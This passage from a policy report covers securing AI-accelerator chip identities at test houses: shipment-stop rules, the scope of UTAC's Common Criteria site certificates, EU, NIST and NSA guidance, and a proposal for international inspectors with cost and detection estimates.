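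### Findings that should stop shipments

| Finding | What to stop | When to resume |
|---|---|---|
| A signature that matches no chip | Endorsements from that HSM | After revoking the certificate and finding who requested it |
| A program file that differs from the approved release | That tester, and every unshipped lot it has run since its last good check | After retesting those lots with the approved program |
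| Missing scrap, or a barcode from another lot | The lot, and disposal of all other scrap | After a full recount with the designer present |
| A sampled chip that fails its challenge or has unlocked fuses | The whole run | After finding the cause and checking every chip it could affect |
| One key in two places | Both identities, and all shipments if a server supplies the device keys | After establishing how the key leaked |

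The designer and the test house should agree on these rules before production starts, because a designer with customers waiting will be tempted to accept the first plausible explanation. It also helps if the person who can stop shipments isn't responsible for meeting delivery dates.

### What site certificates cover

Outside inspectors already evaluate some test houses under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of technology products. Its site certification lets several chipmakers rely on one inspection of a shared factory. The French laboratory SERMA evaluated UTAC's test plant, and France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, certified it.

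UTAC's public document, dated December 2020, refers to EAL6, the second-highest of the standard's seven assurance levels. The evaluation applied only the requirements for the site and the product's life cycle, and the evaluators had no finished product to examine. EAL6 therefore describes how strictly they assessed the site's controls, and a chip doesn't get that rating just because the plant handled it.

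The inspection covers much of what a designer would want to know, including storage, testing, scrap, building access and changes to procedures. UTAC tracks every die and package from start to finish, a practice it calls zero balancing, and audits its own security at least once a year. It guards against collusion between staff and outsiders with training, confidentiality agreements, restricted access and a rule that two people handle the product together. UTAC acknowledges that its measures can't completely stop well-resourced thieves, who might aim to clone devices or introduce forged ones.

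The inspection does not cover some of the most important risks to chip identities. UTAC assumes that the customer's test program behaves securely, leaves the key server to the customer, and excludes the integrity of the production machines.

A certificate for one plant doesn't cover the company's others. UTAC (2025) published a document for a second Singapore plant, which does bumping (adding metal contacts to wafers). The document describes a server for device serial numbers in wording similar to the test plant's, but its listed scope includes only bumping, storage and logistics. Someone who knew only that UTAC had a new certificate in Singapore could easily assume it covered testing.

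Such documents show outsiders which floors and activities the evaluators inspected, which threats the site considered and what it left for its customers to handle. They don't include how many chips went missing, what the evaluators criticised, which customers use the site or whether staff follow the rules on a night shift. The detailed procedures are in internal documents.

Both UTAC documents also claim compliance with BSI-PP-0084, a protection profile for smart-card chips from Germany's cybersecurity agency. A protection profile is a standard set of security requirements for one type of product. This one requires a chip to let the test process store identification data in its permanent memory before delivery. That ensures the chip can hold the data, but not that the test house wrote the right data or reported it truthfully. The 2025 document also cites a newer profile for security subsystems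 inside larger chips, a design closer to that of an accelerator.

The UTAC documents cover security chips and don't mention AI accelerators. It is unclear whether KYEC's Tongluo plant, or any other site reported to test accelerators, holds such a certificate. ASE's certificate for Chungli doesn't show whether its other plants or its subsidiary SPIL are certified. A designer can ask the test house directly for its certificate, and should also ask for the scope and expiry date.

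### The European minimum requirements

The general method for Common Criteria evaluations specifies what evaluators must examine at a site but leaves them to decide which measures are good enough. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023) sets a common minimum to make those decisions more consistent. It was written by a group of European agencies, including the French and German ones. UTAC used the February 2020 version for its test plant and cites the 2023 version for its bumping plant.

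The European Union has since adopted the requirements for EUCC, its own certification scheme based on Common Criteria. The first published EU version, *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was based on the February 2020 text. ENISA's current page, *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2024), lists version 2, dated December 16, 2025, as the one now in force. All developers in the scheme have to meet the minimum, and further requirements may apply to products that need more protection.

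EUCC is voluntary, so a test house that doesn't seek certification for its site or its customers' chips can ignore the requirements. A designer could still write them into a contract. ENISA publishes a checklist that companies can fill in before an audit, which would be a useful starting point for a designer without an audit team.

### Factory cybersecurity standards and NSA guidance

SEMI's E187 standard for factory equipment security, published in January 2022, sets basic requirements for operating systems, networks, malware protection and monitoring. A companion standard, E188, is meant to keep malware out when suppliers install or service a machine. Neither has legal force unless a buyer puts it in a purchase contract. In February 2025, NIST published a draft of a voluntary profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to semiconductor manufacturing.

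These documents can help a test house keep hackers off its testers. They are much less useful against an administrator who already has permission to change files, and they provide no way to match endorsed keys to real chips.

Shared standards for chip identities are still at an early stage. NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026) summarises a January 2026 workshop whose participants called for common terms, several levels of assurance and guidance for AI hardware. They also wanted cryptographic identities and traceability throughout a chip's life.

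American defence programmes have more specific guidance. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) sets out a method for assessing risks in the manufacture of custom chips. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* describes three levels of assurance, based on how much harm a failed or subverted system would do to the country and how critical the chip is to that system.

On August 25, 2026, the NSA released two reports on custom chips. One catalogues threats in 18 categories, and the other recommends protections for the first of three levels (IC News, *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*). Reports for the other two levels are still to come. Rambus notes that the threats include adversaries who interfere during testing and personalisation, the stage when a chip receives its own data.

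The legal force comes mainly from an existing Defense Department instruction, 5200.44. According to Rambus's description of the NSA's account, the instruction requires defence programmes to use accredited suppliers and processes unless they request a waiver. Accreditation can cover test sites. If a programme uses an unaccredited supplier, the new reports recommend extra checks and let the programme choose among several. None of this binds a company that sells accelerators to commercial data centres.

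The guidance also fits accelerators poorly. It mainly covers packages with a single die, while an accelerator package contains several. It does not cover firmware, and it generally treats confidentiality as a separate matter. A leaked device key is a failure of confidentiality, so a designer could follow the guidance closely and still have its devices' identities copied.

### International inspectors at test sites

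If governments relied on chip identities to enforce a treaty, they would probably not accept an audit by the designer or by one country's agency. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), commissioned by Britain's research agency ARIA, contains the most detailed proposal for this situation. It describes a security processor that would sit beside an AI chip and make verifiable claims about what the chip is doing, or enforce rules on it.

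Aarne and Petrie propose that a party other than the manufacturer test every security processor, ideally an international body, several member states, or both. Chips from each production line would go to test sites at random. Each site would have cameras and resident inspectors, for example one from each major bloc at all times. It would also check its staff for links to intelligence agencies. Chips would travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging, and failed devices would go to a trusted facility for destruction.

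Inspectors would also intensively test about one in a thousand finished devices. They would look for unexpected behaviour, try to trigger the device's defences against tampering and compare detailed images of some chips with the design. Aarne and Petrie calculate that this would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10 percent chance of catching a batch of 100.

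Random assignment may be the most useful of these ideas for detecting theft. Suppose two sites each receive 50,000 chips from the same production lines, and 5 percent of the chips are bad. Each site should report about 2,500 rejects, and chance would rarely make the totals differ by more than 140. If someone at one site steals 1 percent of the good chips and logs them as failures, that site will report about 475 more rejects than the other. A badly adjusted tester could produce the same gap, but inspectors would know which site to check. The method needs at least two sites that can test the same chip, which is hard to arrange while capacity is short.

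The staff would be fairly cheap. Keeping one inspector on site around the clock takes about five people, so two blocs with one inspector each would need ten. At $200,000 per person, they would cost $2 million a year, about the price of 67 accelerators at $30,000 each. Intensive testing could cost more. If inspectors tested one in every thousand of a million accelerators and none of those could be sold afterwards, the loss would be $30 million, or 0.1 percent of the output's value. Delays on the test floor might well be the largest expense.

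Trade secrets are a more serious objection. An inspector who counts scrap learns the designer's yield, and one who reads a test program learns how the chip works. Test houses also serve competing designers in the same building. Inspectors could limit what they see by pointing cameras at trays and scrap bins rather than screens, and by comparing hashes instead of reading code. But a matching hash shows only that a program is the approved one, so someone the inspectors trust would still have to review the approved program. The yield would still be almost impossible to hide from anyone who checked the scrap properly.

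Inspectors also need permission to enter from the host government, which may be the one they suspect. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that governments may be able to make companies falsify records, and they expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations that inspectors miss. Many countries don't recognise Taiwan as a state, which complicates inspections there, but there is a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites in Taiwan even though Taiwan isn't a member.

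Aarne and Petrie argue that even an imperfect version of their plan would probably make production harder to attack than the finished devices. This seems plausible if inspectors can move freely and choose their own samples. If the host government can decide which rooms they enter or delay them for a day, it could prepare the site before they arrive. The inspectors would then have to rely mainly on chips they collected and tested in other countries.
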